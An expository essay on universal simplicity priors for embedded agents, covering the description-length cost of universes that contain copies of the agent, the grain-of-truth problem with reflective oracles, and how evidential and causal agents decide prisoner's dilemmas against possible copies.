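# Occam's Razor and Universes That Contain Copies of the Agent

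## Why a second copy of the agent adds few bits

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Its prior, meaning the weights it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence, therefore has to cover whole universes that include the agent itself. According to one argument, simpler universes deserve more weight, and a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler than a universe with two different agents, so the agent should take seriously the possibility that others decide as it does.

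A prior that favours simple universes weights each universe by its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. Under the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a universe with a description length of K bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The universe here includes the agent, so its program has to generate both the agent's policy and the environment. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's history into an action or into probabilities of actions. The environment responds to each action with a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, and it may contain other agents.

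Suppose a programmer has written such a program and wants to add a second agent with the same policy as the first. She can reuse the existing routine by adding a line that runs it on a second stream of inputs and feeds the result back into the world somewhere else. The new text consists of the call and the details of which signals reach the second agent and what its actions move. An agent that has nothing in common with the first needs the same kind of details plus its whole code.

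*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this saving in one of its proofs. The proof takes a machine that generates a universe containing a given policy and wraps it in a larger machine that uses the policy twice, once to choose the agent's actions and once, after relabelling the outputs, to generate what the agent perceives. The larger machine defines the original procedure once and refers back to it, so its description is longer than the original's by at most a constant. That constant is the same however complicated the policy is, so reusing the policy saves more, compared with describing it twice, when the policy is more complicated.

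### The inequality behind the repeat call

Let x and y be the code of two policies, and let K(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Then

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. The last term but one, K(y | x), is a conditional description length: *One Adaptive Trailing Head Can Outperform Many Oblivious Trailing Heads* (2026) defines it as the length of the shortest program that outputs the one string when it receives the other as input. The inequality is easy to prove, because one can simply build the program. Run the shortest program for x, hand the result to the shortest program that makes y out of x, and print both. The constant pays for the glue.

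If the two policies x and y are identical, K(y | x) is the length of the instruction "output the input", which is a handful of bits for any x. If they are unrelated, knowing x doesn't help produce y, so K(y | x) is about K(y) and the pair takes about K(x) + K(y) bits. Up to a constant, no pair takes more than this, by a theorem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Policies that share some of their code fall in between. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures the overlap by the mutual information K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the number of bits that a joint description saves over two separate ones. This is nearly K(x) for a copy and nearly zero for an unrelated policy. Meulemans and colleagues' formal measure of similarity between an agent and its environment is based on the same kind of saving.

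These quantities apply to two particular agents, so we don't have to specify what population the agents came from. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the corresponding equation concerns averages over a probability distribution, which hide individual differences. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it remarkable that the algorithmic version holds for individual objects.

The inequality gives only an upper bound, though. That is enough to show that a copy of the agent adds few bits, but showing that an unrelated agent adds many also requires a lower bound. The exact chain rule says that K(x, y) equals K(y) + K(x | y, K(y)) up to a constant, so the program for x must receive the number K(y) along with y. Omitting K(y) can introduce an error that grows with the logarithm of the strings' length, which is about ten for strings of a thousand bits. An error of that order is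 small compared with the number of bits needed to describe a whole agent, but it is as large as the number one might assign to a repeat call. Small differences between second agents that each add few bits therefore deserve little trust.

A short conditional description does not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also gives the rule that K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant, for any computable transformation f. If f is "choose the opposite action", the result is a program that runs the agent's code and then reverses the answer, and it takes only a few more bits to describe than a true copy. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge something close to this in a footnote, where they say that they strictly measure the coupling between policy and environment, and that a prior could in principle couple an environment to a policy quite unlike anything in it. A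 prior is coupled if learning about the agent's own policy changes the agent's beliefs about its environment.

### A worked count

In an invented example, the laws of a world take 300 bits and the agent takes 1,000. A place for a second agent takes 50 bits, and calling the first agent's code again takes 10. The table also includes three other kinds of second agent. One has a trivial policy, such as always taking the first available action, which takes 5 bits. The contrarian takes 15 bits more than the plain call. The third reuses part of the agent's code through the same call but needs 400 bits of its own.

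| World | Laws | Agent | Place | Second policy | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 300 | 1,000 | none | none | 1,300 |
| With a trivial second agent | 300 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 1,355 |
| With a copy | 300 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1,360 |
| With a contrarian | 300 | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 1,375 |
| With a partly similar agent | 300 | 1,000 | 50 | 410 | 1,760 |
| With one particular unrelated agent | 300 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,350 |

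The world with the copy is 990 bits shorter than the world with the unrelated agent, so it has 2⁹⁹⁰ times the weight. The simplicity argument usually involves this comparison. Meulemans and colleagues write that universes whose agents share functional similarities are simpler to describe than universes where each agent is different. The bit count supports their claim when the number of agents and the complexity of each are fixed.

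Changing the reference machine is unlikely to close this 990-bit gap. *Why Occam's Razor* (Standish, 2018) explains that a program written for one universal machine will run on another if it is preceded by a translator, which is a program that describes the first machine in terms of the second. Changing machines therefore changes description lengths by at most the length of the translator. To close the gap, the translator would have to be about as long as the agent itself.

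A world with a copy of the agent takes 60 more bits to describe than a world where the agent is alone, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. If a second agent exists, simplicity favours a copy over a different, complicated agent, but it gives the agent no reason to expect a second agent at all.

The harder comparison is between the copy and all other second agents together, since there are many of them and some are very simple. The trivial policy in the table already outweighs the copy by 2⁵, or 32 to one, and the prior gives weight to every other short policy as well. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an upper bound of 1 on the sum of 2⁻ᴷ over all strings, and the same bound holds when the programs can read the agent's code as an input. So all the worlds that combine these laws and this agent with some second agent in this place have a total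 weight of at most 2⁻¹³⁵⁰. The copy's world has a weight of 2⁻¹³⁶⁰, which is at least 1/1,024 of that total.

That share is small, but it is far larger than the one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the copy would get if the program had to write out its code afresh. The repeat call raises the share to about a tenth of a percent, which does not make the copy the most probable hypothesis. Unlike the first result, this one depends heavily on the reference machine. If a repeat call takes 3 bits, the guaranteed share is one in eight; if it takes 30, the share is about one in a billion. Meulemans and colleagues note that fixing the prior by description length removes one arbitrary choice but introduces another, the choice of machine and encoding.

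### What the other agent's behaviour adds

Suppose the agent, which has observed nothing so far, now watches the second agent for a while. Describing what the second agent does takes 100 bits for someone who knows the laws but has no access to the agent's code, as it would if the second agent made 100 yes-or-no choices without any pattern. Suppose also that the agent's own policy, given the same inputs, produces exactly these choices.

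The world with the copy still takes 1,360 bits to describe, because the record follows from code that its program already contains. By contrast, a policy that shares no code with the agent might carry the 100 bits as a script, adding them to its program. Another might toss a fair coin at every choice, which takes very few bits to program but gives the actual record a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Adding up all the policies of this kind does not avoid the penalty. Standish writes the universal prior as a sum over all the programs that lead to the same result, and the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory puts that sum at about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the description length of the result. For a result of 100 bits, the combined weight of the rivals without shared code therefore falls by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. It began at no more than 1,024 times the copy's weight, so it ends about 2⁹⁰ times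 smaller than the copy's.

The same record removes the advantage of the world without a second agent. A program for that world must still produce the behaviour observed in the agent's surroundings. If the laws do not produce it, the program has to include it explicitly at the right place, which makes the total length 300 + 1,000 + 50 + 100 = 1,450 bits. The program for the world with the copy, which had been 60 bits longer, is now 90 bits shorter.

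With these numbers, even a dozen bits of matching behaviour would favour the copy, since the repeat call adds only ten. But a long record can contain few bits, because repeating the same action eventually stops adding information. If the second agent cooperates a hundred times in a row, the record has a very short description, and a policy that always cooperates explains it as well as a copy would. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. In a repeated version that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, the combined weight of the policies other than the copy shrinks as rounds of mutual defection accumulate, but converges to a limit that may be above zero.

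Matching behaviour also fails to rule out rival policies that share the agent's code. For example, a policy could call the agent's routine in every situation seen so far and do something else in a future one. It would fit the record perfectly, and its description would be longer than an exact copy's only by the length of the exception, perhaps 15 or 20 bits. The evidence therefore shifts weight from policies that don't share the agent's code to those that do, but it separates the copy from close variants only where they would already have acted differently.

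The agent must also have grounds for thinking that its own policy would have produced the record. An agent like the one Meulemans and colleagues describe starts out uncertain about its own policy and learns about it from its own actions, much as it learns about everything else. If it has never faced choices like those it sees the other agent face, it cannot yet tell whether that agent is behaving as it would.

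### Copies that simple laws produce

In everything above, somebody writes the agent's code into the program and then writes a line that calls it again. A stronger version of the argument does without both. Let the program contain only simple laws and a simple starting condition, and let it run a very large world. Agents then arise inside that world as stars and crystals do, and the agent's 1,000 bits never appear in the program at all. If the world is large and varied enough, the process that yields the agent once will yield it many times. Further copies cost nothing, since no line of the program mentions any of them. (A copy that someone puts into an environment in order to pose a decision problem is a different case: there the line that calls the agent's code again is the only reason the copy exists.)

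A whole collection can be simpler than its members. Standish starts from an extreme case, the set of all infinite strings of zeros and ones. He observes that this set contains no information, because picking out the whole set fixes no bits, though any particular string in it may take a great many bits to specify. He then assumes that an observer should expect to find itself in one of the universes of greatest weight that are compatible with its existence, and concludes that it should expect one of the simplest universes able to support self-aware structures. Standish is explaining why the laws of physics are simple, and he does not discuss copies of a decision-maker. Extending his conclusion to copies requires the additional premise that a simple universe with observers in it is also big enough to repeat them.

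Making a world larger usually adds few bits to its description. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a bound under which a whole number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so a patternless number of a hundred digits takes up to about 350 bits. The number 10¹⁰⁰ takes very few, because "ten to the hundredth" is already most of the program, and a world of unlimited size may need no number at all. In the worst case for repetition, agents arise only when chance assembles their 1,000 bits, and a second instance then requires something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. That number is absurdly large physically, but it is very short to write down, so description length puts hardly any penalty on a world that offers that many attempts.

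In the worked count, a second agent added 60 bits. But under laws that produce many agents, the program may need extra text to have only one. It might stop the world at a size just small enough to hold one instance, and that size may be a number with no short description. Or it might let the laws run and delete the other instances, specifying the place and time of each deletion as an exception. Exceptions to simple laws can take many bits to describe. Standish gives the example of air molecules that come together to form a fire-breathing dragon. A description of that event would have to specify the states of some 10³⁰ molecules.

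A world with only one copy of the agent may not take extra bits to describe. Its laws may make such agents exceedingly rare, and it may have a finite size that is easy to state and too small for two copies. Nobody has shown that the simplest worlds containing a given agent contain many copies of it, and whether they do presumably depends on the agent. If an agent's code is mostly an accident of its surroundings, a second copy would appear only if those surroundings recurred too.

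Laws that produce many copies of the agent will also produce near-copies, contrarians and complete strangers, possibly in far greater numbers. The existence of copies somewhere therefore does not make the other agent in an interaction one of them, and the agent still needs evidence of the kind described in the last section to conclude that it is. The program must also specify which of the many instances is the agent whose history it is supposed to generate, and the bits needed to do this reduce the saving.

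### Shared origin and convergent solutions

Drawing on earlier work on embedded agency and decision theory, Meulemans and colleagues name two more promising ways to get a second instance of an agent than chance assembly. Agents can have a shared creation process, as when several AI systems are instances of one base model or when organisms share genes. They can also reach a convergent solution, developing analogous strategies because they face similar tasks. Both are common, and in both cases a program can specify something once and reuse it, but the resulting agents are not equally similar in the two cases.

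A shared origin can yield exact copies. A policy is a rule from histories to actions, so two runs of the same trained model, with the same weights and settings, have strictly the same policy. They are still copies if they receive different inputs and therefore act differently. They are also still copies if the policy is random, although their actions are then less closely linked. A random policy fixes only the probabilities of actions, so two copies with the same history draw separately from the same distribution and may act differently.

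More often, agents with a shared origin are similar but not identical. If two models are trained further from the same base model, specifying the second takes a repeat call plus a description of how it differs from the first. The partly similar agent in the table, at 1,760 bits, is an example. Its world has more weight than the unrelated agent's by a factor of 2⁵⁹⁰ and less than the copy's by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. Organisms differ even more, because genes set a programme of development, and chance and circumstance determine much of the rest. The number of shared bits also doesn't show what those bits do. Two agents may have the same machinery for sight and language but differ in the few hundred bits that determine whether they keep a promise.

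Convergence begins with behaviour. If a task has exactly one best policy and both agents find it, they act identically on that task even if they were designed independently and their code is very different. That can be enough for a copy. Meulemans and colleagues identify a universe with the probabilities it generates, regardless of which machine generates them, so two different programs that implement the same rule count as one policy. But the agents have to agree on every history they might face, which is a demanding condition outside narrow tasks. Two calculators agree on all sums, but two negotiators who have both learned to open with a high offer may agree on little else. In general, convergence makes agents behave alike in situations where the task determines what to do.

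Convergent solutions also provide more fragile evidence than two runs of one program do. Meulemans and colleagues use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle to explain the link between an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about others. The agents' policies have a common cause, and uncertainty about that cause links the beliefs. With convergent solutions, the cause is the task. While the agent is still working out what the task demands, the answer it reaches is good evidence about what another competent agent will do. Once it knows the answer, it can predict the other agent from the task alone, and its own choice adds no evidence. With two runs of one program, the cause is the program itself, including its quirks. The agent seldom knows the program well enough to fully predict its own next action, so that action is usually still evidence about what the other run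 will do.

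## Whether the universal prior includes worlds that contain the agent

The bit counts above are valid only if some program on the reference machine produces the agent's policy. If no program does, the agent's universe is missing from the hypotheses and has a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the latest step, so a weight of zero stays zero. A universe with two copies of the agent therefore gets no weight if it is missing from the hypotheses, however simple it is.

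A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the actual universe. Meulemans and colleagues show that the predictions of an agent with such a prior converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even if other agents in the world keep learning and changing. These predictions cover the entire future, including the agent's own actions. A simplicity prior also limits the total prediction loss to at most the description length of the actual universe, so an agent in the 1,360-bit world of the worked count would lose at most 1,360 bits over its whole life. Without a grain of truth, neither guarantee holds. The predictions might still be good because some other hypothesis may happen to behave like the actual universe, but the simplicity of the actual universe would not be the reason.

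### Probabilities that a program can approach from below

The standard universal prior covers the lower semicomputable distributions. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can print estimates of it that never fall and that converge to it. For example, suppose we want the probability that a machine fed with coin flips produces output beginning with 0110. We can try more and more sequences of flips, run each for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of those that have already produced 0110. The total never falls, but we can never declare it final, because a run that has printed nothing so far may print something later or loop forever. Because some runs loop forever without printing another symbol, the probabilities of the next symbols can add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the history stops.

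The weighted sum of all these distributions is itself lower semicomputable, so a predictor that uses the universal prior and only observes is among its own hypotheses. This may not hold for an agent that uses the predictions to choose actions. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a universal prior over environments and takes the action with the highest expected discounted future reward. Suppose the calculation so far shows that one action's value is at least 0.6 and the other's is at least 0.5. Further computation may raise the second figure to 0.7. A program that had already assigned some probability to the first action could not lower that probability, because its estimates must never fall, and it can never establish that the order is final.

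AIXI is not lower semicomputable, as Meulemans and colleagues note in their review of earlier results. It is not even limit computable, a weaker property that lets estimates rise and fall as long as they converge. A version that accepts nearly optimal actions is limit computable, but still not lower semicomputable.

AIXI can be defined in a page of mathematics, but no program produces its policy, so it has no description length on the reference machine. As Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it." The hypotheses therefore don't include any universe that contains an exact AIXI, whether as the agent itself or as another agent it meets.

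### Two agents that must list each other

Meulemans and colleagues examine what happens when two players try to add the missing policies to their lists. Both know the rules of the game but not each other's policy, so each keeps a weighted list of policies the other might have and plays the best response to it. If player 1's best response is missing from player 2's list, we add it. This changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps its best response, which may then be missing from player 1's list. Adding that one changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. The process stops only at a fixed point, where each player's list already contains the other's best response.

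Some short lists have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The list contains, for every round t, the policy "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", and also the same policy with no set round for defecting. Whatever weights a player puts on these, the best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon and then defect, and that policy is also on the list. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other's last move, the best response may no longer be on the list.

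The grain of truth problem is to find a large list that is closed in this way, ideally one containing every computable policy. Before 2016, only small examples like this one were known, and several impossibility theorems had ruled out lists with certain combinations of properties.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth recalls thinking, early in his work with Hutter, that he had solved embedded agency by applying the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the resulting agent, joint AIXI. This agent conditions on its own actions, so an action can change its beliefs about what kind of world it is in. But it chooses actions by planning rather than drawing them from its own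 predictive distribution, and its policy, like AIXI's, is not lower semicomputable, so it still has no grain of truth.

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint prior on a very simple environment. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its reward always equals its latest action. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint prior never securely learns this rule. The probability of the next reward repeatedly falls short of one, by enough that the probability of the whole run of rewards, given the actions, shrinks to zero. Under AIXI's ordinary prior over environments, that probability stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions.

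This environment resembles a meeting with a copy. If the agent has a deterministic policy and its copy always gets the same inputs, the copy always makes the same move as the agent. So the failure concerns the regularity that an agent would have to learn before it could expect its copy to act as it does.

But the failure requires an incomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the sequence because they found little they could safely assume about an agent's planned actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

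A small change to the prior also removes the failure. If we rescale the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to one, predictions of the next percept converge to certainty in every deterministic environment in this class, again whatever the actions. Together, the two results show that the original version fails because it keeps assigning probability to the history being about to stop, not because it keeps assigning probability to the wrong reward. Rescaling removes the probability of stopping.

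Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to random environments, though they leave the question open, and they have no guarantee that the learning is fast. The result also covers a copy only when it acts in lockstep with the agent, meaning that its move is a simple function of the agent's own. If the copy gets different inputs, its move comes from applying an incomputable policy to a different history, and the theorem does not apply.

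### An oracle that answers questions about itself

A more thorough repair enlarges the set of hypotheses. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that programs can query for answers that no program could compute. With an ordinary oracle the problem recurs, because an agent that plans over all programs with access to the oracle would need a stronger oracle. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may query the same oracle.

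Each query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the program, run on that input with access to the oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. If the program may loop forever, the oracle can assign the probability that it does so to either output.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite yes would make that probability 0, and a definite no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent response is to answer by tossing a fair coin, because the program then prints 1 with probability exactly one half, where the rules allow any answer.

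Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to include the agent's policy among its own hypotheses. Their hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The agent's mixture over these environments is one of them, because a program can narrow down any probability by repeating a query with different values of p, each time halving the interval that contains the probability.

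The remaining step is the choice of action, which is where lower semicomputability failed. Let V(a) and V(b) be the expected values of two actions, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that prints 1 with probability

½ + (V(a) − V(b)) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If V(a) is 0.7 and V(b) is 0.5, the program prints 1 with probability 0.6, the oracle answers yes, and the agent takes action a. If b is better, the answer is no. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. A single query settles a comparison that rising estimates could never settle. The optimal policy is therefore something that a program with the oracle can carry out, so environments that contain it are on the list.

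The result holds for every lower semicomputable prior over these environments, and the class includes all computable policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that several agents of equal power can share a world and each still have a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats agents that know only that their game belongs to some countable class. Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction from environments to whole universes, which an embedded agent needs for its prior to be coupled.

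Even so, an agent can have a grain of truth and act badly. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who repeatedly play matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first agent plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing its play, but each has a prior that puts nearly all its weight on worlds where any departure from its routine brings zero reward forever. Both priors include the true world, but neither agent ever departs from its routine, so neither learns that the penalty doesn't exist. In the same way, an agent could have its copy among its hypotheses and never learn what happens when it cooperates.

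### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, built around a predictor. Each query asks whether the next bit after a given history has a probability greater than p under one particular universal mixture, rather than under a program named in the query. As with the older oracle, the answer may be random when the probability equals p exactly. The mixture is a weighted sum over programs that can query this same oracle, so the predictor covers worlds whose inhabitants use the predictor. They call this predictor the reflective universal inductor and prove that one exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior.

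The two constructions treat endless loops differently. A reflective oracle assigns the probability lost to these loops to an output of 0 or 1 in a way unrelated to simplicity, and this affects the agent's predictions. The inductor leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's original prior does, so it is arguably the more faithful version of Occam's razor.

In exchange, all agents that use the same inductor must share its prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Programs must also fix how many queries they will make before they print each bit, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead with a small error. Over time, these agents plan further ahead and the error shrinks. The inductor's hypotheses include universes that contain these agents.

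Both repairs also change the bit counts. The oracle doesn't count toward a program's length, so an ideal planner that no ordinary program could produce can be written as a fairly short program that sets up the comparison, sends the query and acts on the answer. If that program takes 200 bits, a copy's advantage over an equally long stranger is at most about 200 bits, not the 990 in the worked count. Two such planners with different goals would also share most of their code.

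### What the repairs cost

Neither oracle is computable, but Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit computable, by describing a search that finds it. At stage k, the search has provisional answers to the first k queries, to a precision of k binary digits. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that no answer breaks the rules. If no extension of the current answers passes, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell whether a given answer has settled yet. Wyeth and Hutter count limit computability in the oracle's favour, since AIXI itself may be harder to compute. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain of truth problem, but cautions that agent models based on them still have major limitations.

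The oracle, like the reference machine, has to be chosen. Different reflective oracles can give different answers in borderline cases, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior has only one inductor. Wyeth suspects that games against copies would need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but he has not studied the question. If the outcome between copies depends on the choice of oracle, the preference for simplicity alone doesn't determine the outcome.

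A less obvious drawback is that changing the agent's prior also changes the actual universe, as Meulemans and colleagues point out. The universe includes the agent's policy, and an agent that plans works out its policy from its prior. In the usual theory, by contrast, the environment is the same whatever prior the agent has.

Two agents could differ only in their reference machines, so that a repeat call takes 3 bits for one and 30 for the other. If each plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the first may cooperate because it gives the copy enough weight, while the second defects. The copies would then also make different moves, because each copy has the same prior as its agent.

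The prior comes first and the policy and universe follow from it, so there is no vicious circle. But the usual defence of Occam's razor becomes harder to state. That defence would fix the world, compare priors, and show that an agent whose prior favours simplicity learns faster if the world is simple. Here, changing the prior also changes the world, because the world contains the agent. An agent with a convoluted prior needs a longer program, which makes its universe more complex than it would be with a simple prior.

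### Agents that run on real computers

A real AI system is a program, so its policy is computable. If the rest of its world is also computable, the standard universal prior already includes its universe, along with any exact copies of the agent, without needing an oracle. But the agent can't compute that prior, so it has to use a computable substitute, which again excludes the agent's universe, this time because that universe takes too long to simulate.

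Suppose an agent tests every program of up to 30 bits and runs each for a million steps. There are about two billion of these programs, so each decision takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. Unless there is a shortcut, no hypothesis that stops after a million steps can reproduce the agent's behaviour, and the agent's own code may well be longer than 30 bits. Raising the limits doesn't help, because the agent then takes longer too. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

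However, a hypothesis can describe a copy's behavior without simulating the copy. "The other agent does what I do" is short and takes almost no computing to evaluate once the agent has chosen an action. This is enough for a copy in the same position, but if the copy is in a different position, the agent has to work out what it would do there, which may take as much computing as making its own decision.

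Meulemans and colleagues regard a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another as a practical counterpart to their inductor. Such a network returns a prediction immediately, without getting caught in a regress. If its predictions are imperfect, it can reason explicitly through a few levels of "she expects that I expect", which adds computation but no new information. They consider it an open problem whether training can make networks approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, since an agent with AIXI's resources never has to limit its thinking or use a calculator.

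The weight a trained network gives to worlds containing a copy of the agent depends on the data and the training method as well as on any preference for simplicity. If agents in the training data seldom met their own copies, the network may give such worlds very little weight, even if they take few bits to describe.

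## How much weight on copies a decision needs

Whether a small weight on copies matters depends on the decision the agent faces. One example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives weight m to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy that will make the same move. If the other player is not a copy, it cooperates with probability q, independently of what the agent does.

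Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect upon learning that it had taken it. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability m + (1 − m)q. If the agent defects, that probability is only (1 − m)q, because a copy would defect too. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2m + 2(1 − m)q

defect: 1 + 2(1 − m)q

The terms containing q cancel, leaving a difference of 2m − 1. An evidential agent therefore cooperates only if m exceeds 1/2, however friendly or hostile it expects strangers to be.

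The terms cancel because defecting against a stranger gains exactly 1 in either case: 3 instead of 2 if the stranger cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. For general payoffs, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. The agent cooperates if

m / (1 − m) > [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / (R − P)

The numerator is the average loss from cooperating with a stranger, and the denominator is the gain from cooperating with a copy. If mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and a lone defector gets 11, with the other payoffs unchanged, any weight on copies above 1/10 is enough to favor cooperating. The bit count in the worked example guaranteed copies a weight of only 1/1,024. At that weight, cooperating is better only if the gain with a copy is more than 1,023 times the loss with a stranger.

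So far, the agent's action has been no evidence about whether the other player is a copy. If it is evidence, we need two weights: m_C, the weight on a copy given that the agent cooperates, and m_D, the weight given that it defects. With the original payoffs, the condition for cooperating becomes

(1 − q)m_C + q·m_D > 1/2

The behaviour of strangers now matters. Suppose m_C is 0.8 and m_D is 0.3. If strangers cooperate 20% of the time, the left side is 0.70 and the agent cooperates. If they cooperate 90% of the time, it is 0.35 and the agent defects. When strangers rarely cooperate, cooperating leads to a good outcome mainly if the other player is a copy, so m_C matters most. When they nearly always cooperate, the main risk in defecting is that a copy will defect too, so m_D matters most.

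### Positive dependence is not enough

An evidential agent cooperates only if its action is strong enough evidence about the other player's action to meet the threshold. We can express this threshold as mutual information, the average number of bits that one player's action provides about the other's. If each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, they make the same move with probability (1 + m)/2, and the mutual information is 1 − H((1 + m)/2), where H is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no event with that probability. At m = 1/2, the moves match three times out of four, and the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

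By contrast, 0.01 bits corresponds to an m of about 0.12. The moves then match 56% of the time, so the expected payoff is 1.12 for cooperating and 1.88 for defecting. The agent therefore defects, even though its action is evidence about the other's.

The figure of 0.19 bits assumes that cooperation and defection are equally likely. If an agent is certain it faces a copy and 99% confident that both will cooperate, the mutual information between their actions is only about 0.08 bits, because neither action is very uncertain. The agent still cooperates, since m is 1. Mutual information also ignores the direction of the dependence. It is a full bit when the other player always does the opposite of the agent, even though defecting then yields 3 and cooperating yields 0.

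This quantity differs from the information between policy and environment, which Meulemans and colleagues use to measure functional similarity. For each universe, they divide its prior weight by the product of the separate prior weights of its policy and its environment, then take the logarithm. They average the result over all universes. This average measures how much knowing the agent's whole policy would reveal about the environment, and a single action may reveal almost none of that information.

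Meulemans and colleagues note that a prior can be very strongly coupled and still make exactly the same predictions as the prior with the coupling removed. Suppose that, in a one-round game, the players either each toss a fair coin to choose an action or each have a fixed action, and that these two cases are equally likely. The fixed actions are independent, and each is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. The agent's policy then reveals one bit about the other player, namely whether it tosses a coin. The agent's action reveals nothing, because the other player cooperates with probability one half in either case.

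When the players move simultaneously, their policies are the only link between their actions, so the information between the actions can't exceed the information between policy and environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that simplicity priors are always coupled, which means that the information between policy and environment is above zero, but this doesn't set a minimum for the information between the actions.

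### Sharing the decision procedure

The agent's partner only has to make the same move as the agent in this game, so it need not be an exact copy. Two trading programs, for example, might differ in their data, their goals in other markets and most of their code, but call the same routine to decide simple games of this kind. If the routine receives the same inputs in both programs, they will make the same choice here. Weight on such a partner counts toward m just as weight on an exact copy does.

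The idea is older than the work on simplicity priors. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) traces it to superrationality, a form of reasoning Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983. Players who know they are all equally rational take into account that the others will reason as they do. The dependence between their choices requires only that they apply the same logic to the same assumptions.

Counting partners that share the agent's routine but aren't exact copies raises the total weight that a simplicity prior can give to copies. A partner that needs 400 bits of its own is far less probable than an exact copy, but there are many such partners, and together they may have comparable weight. But some near-copies don't count, such as the contrarian from the worked count. Even an exact copy may not count if its policy is random. If both agents are known to cooperate with probability 0.9, neither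 agent's draw is evidence about the other's.

### How an agent's own action changes its beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues have the agent apply Bayes' rule to its actions as well as its percepts. For each available action, the agent reweights the universes by the probability each one gives to that action, then uses the new weights to predict its next percept. It takes the action with the highest expected value.

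An example adapted from one of theirs shows the effect. Two universes have equal weight. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The players draw separately, so neither move affects the other. Before the agent considers its own action, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5. Cooperating is nine times as likely in the first universe as in the second, so conditioning on it raises the first universe's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the other player cooperates then rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the agent defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. The expected payoff is therefore 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting.

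A causal agent with the same prior doesn't show this effect. Causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside, which cuts the link between the action and whatever would normally have produced it. The action therefore carries no information about the agent's policy, and so none about the universe. While the agent compares its options, the weights and the other player's probability of cooperating all stay at 0.5, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

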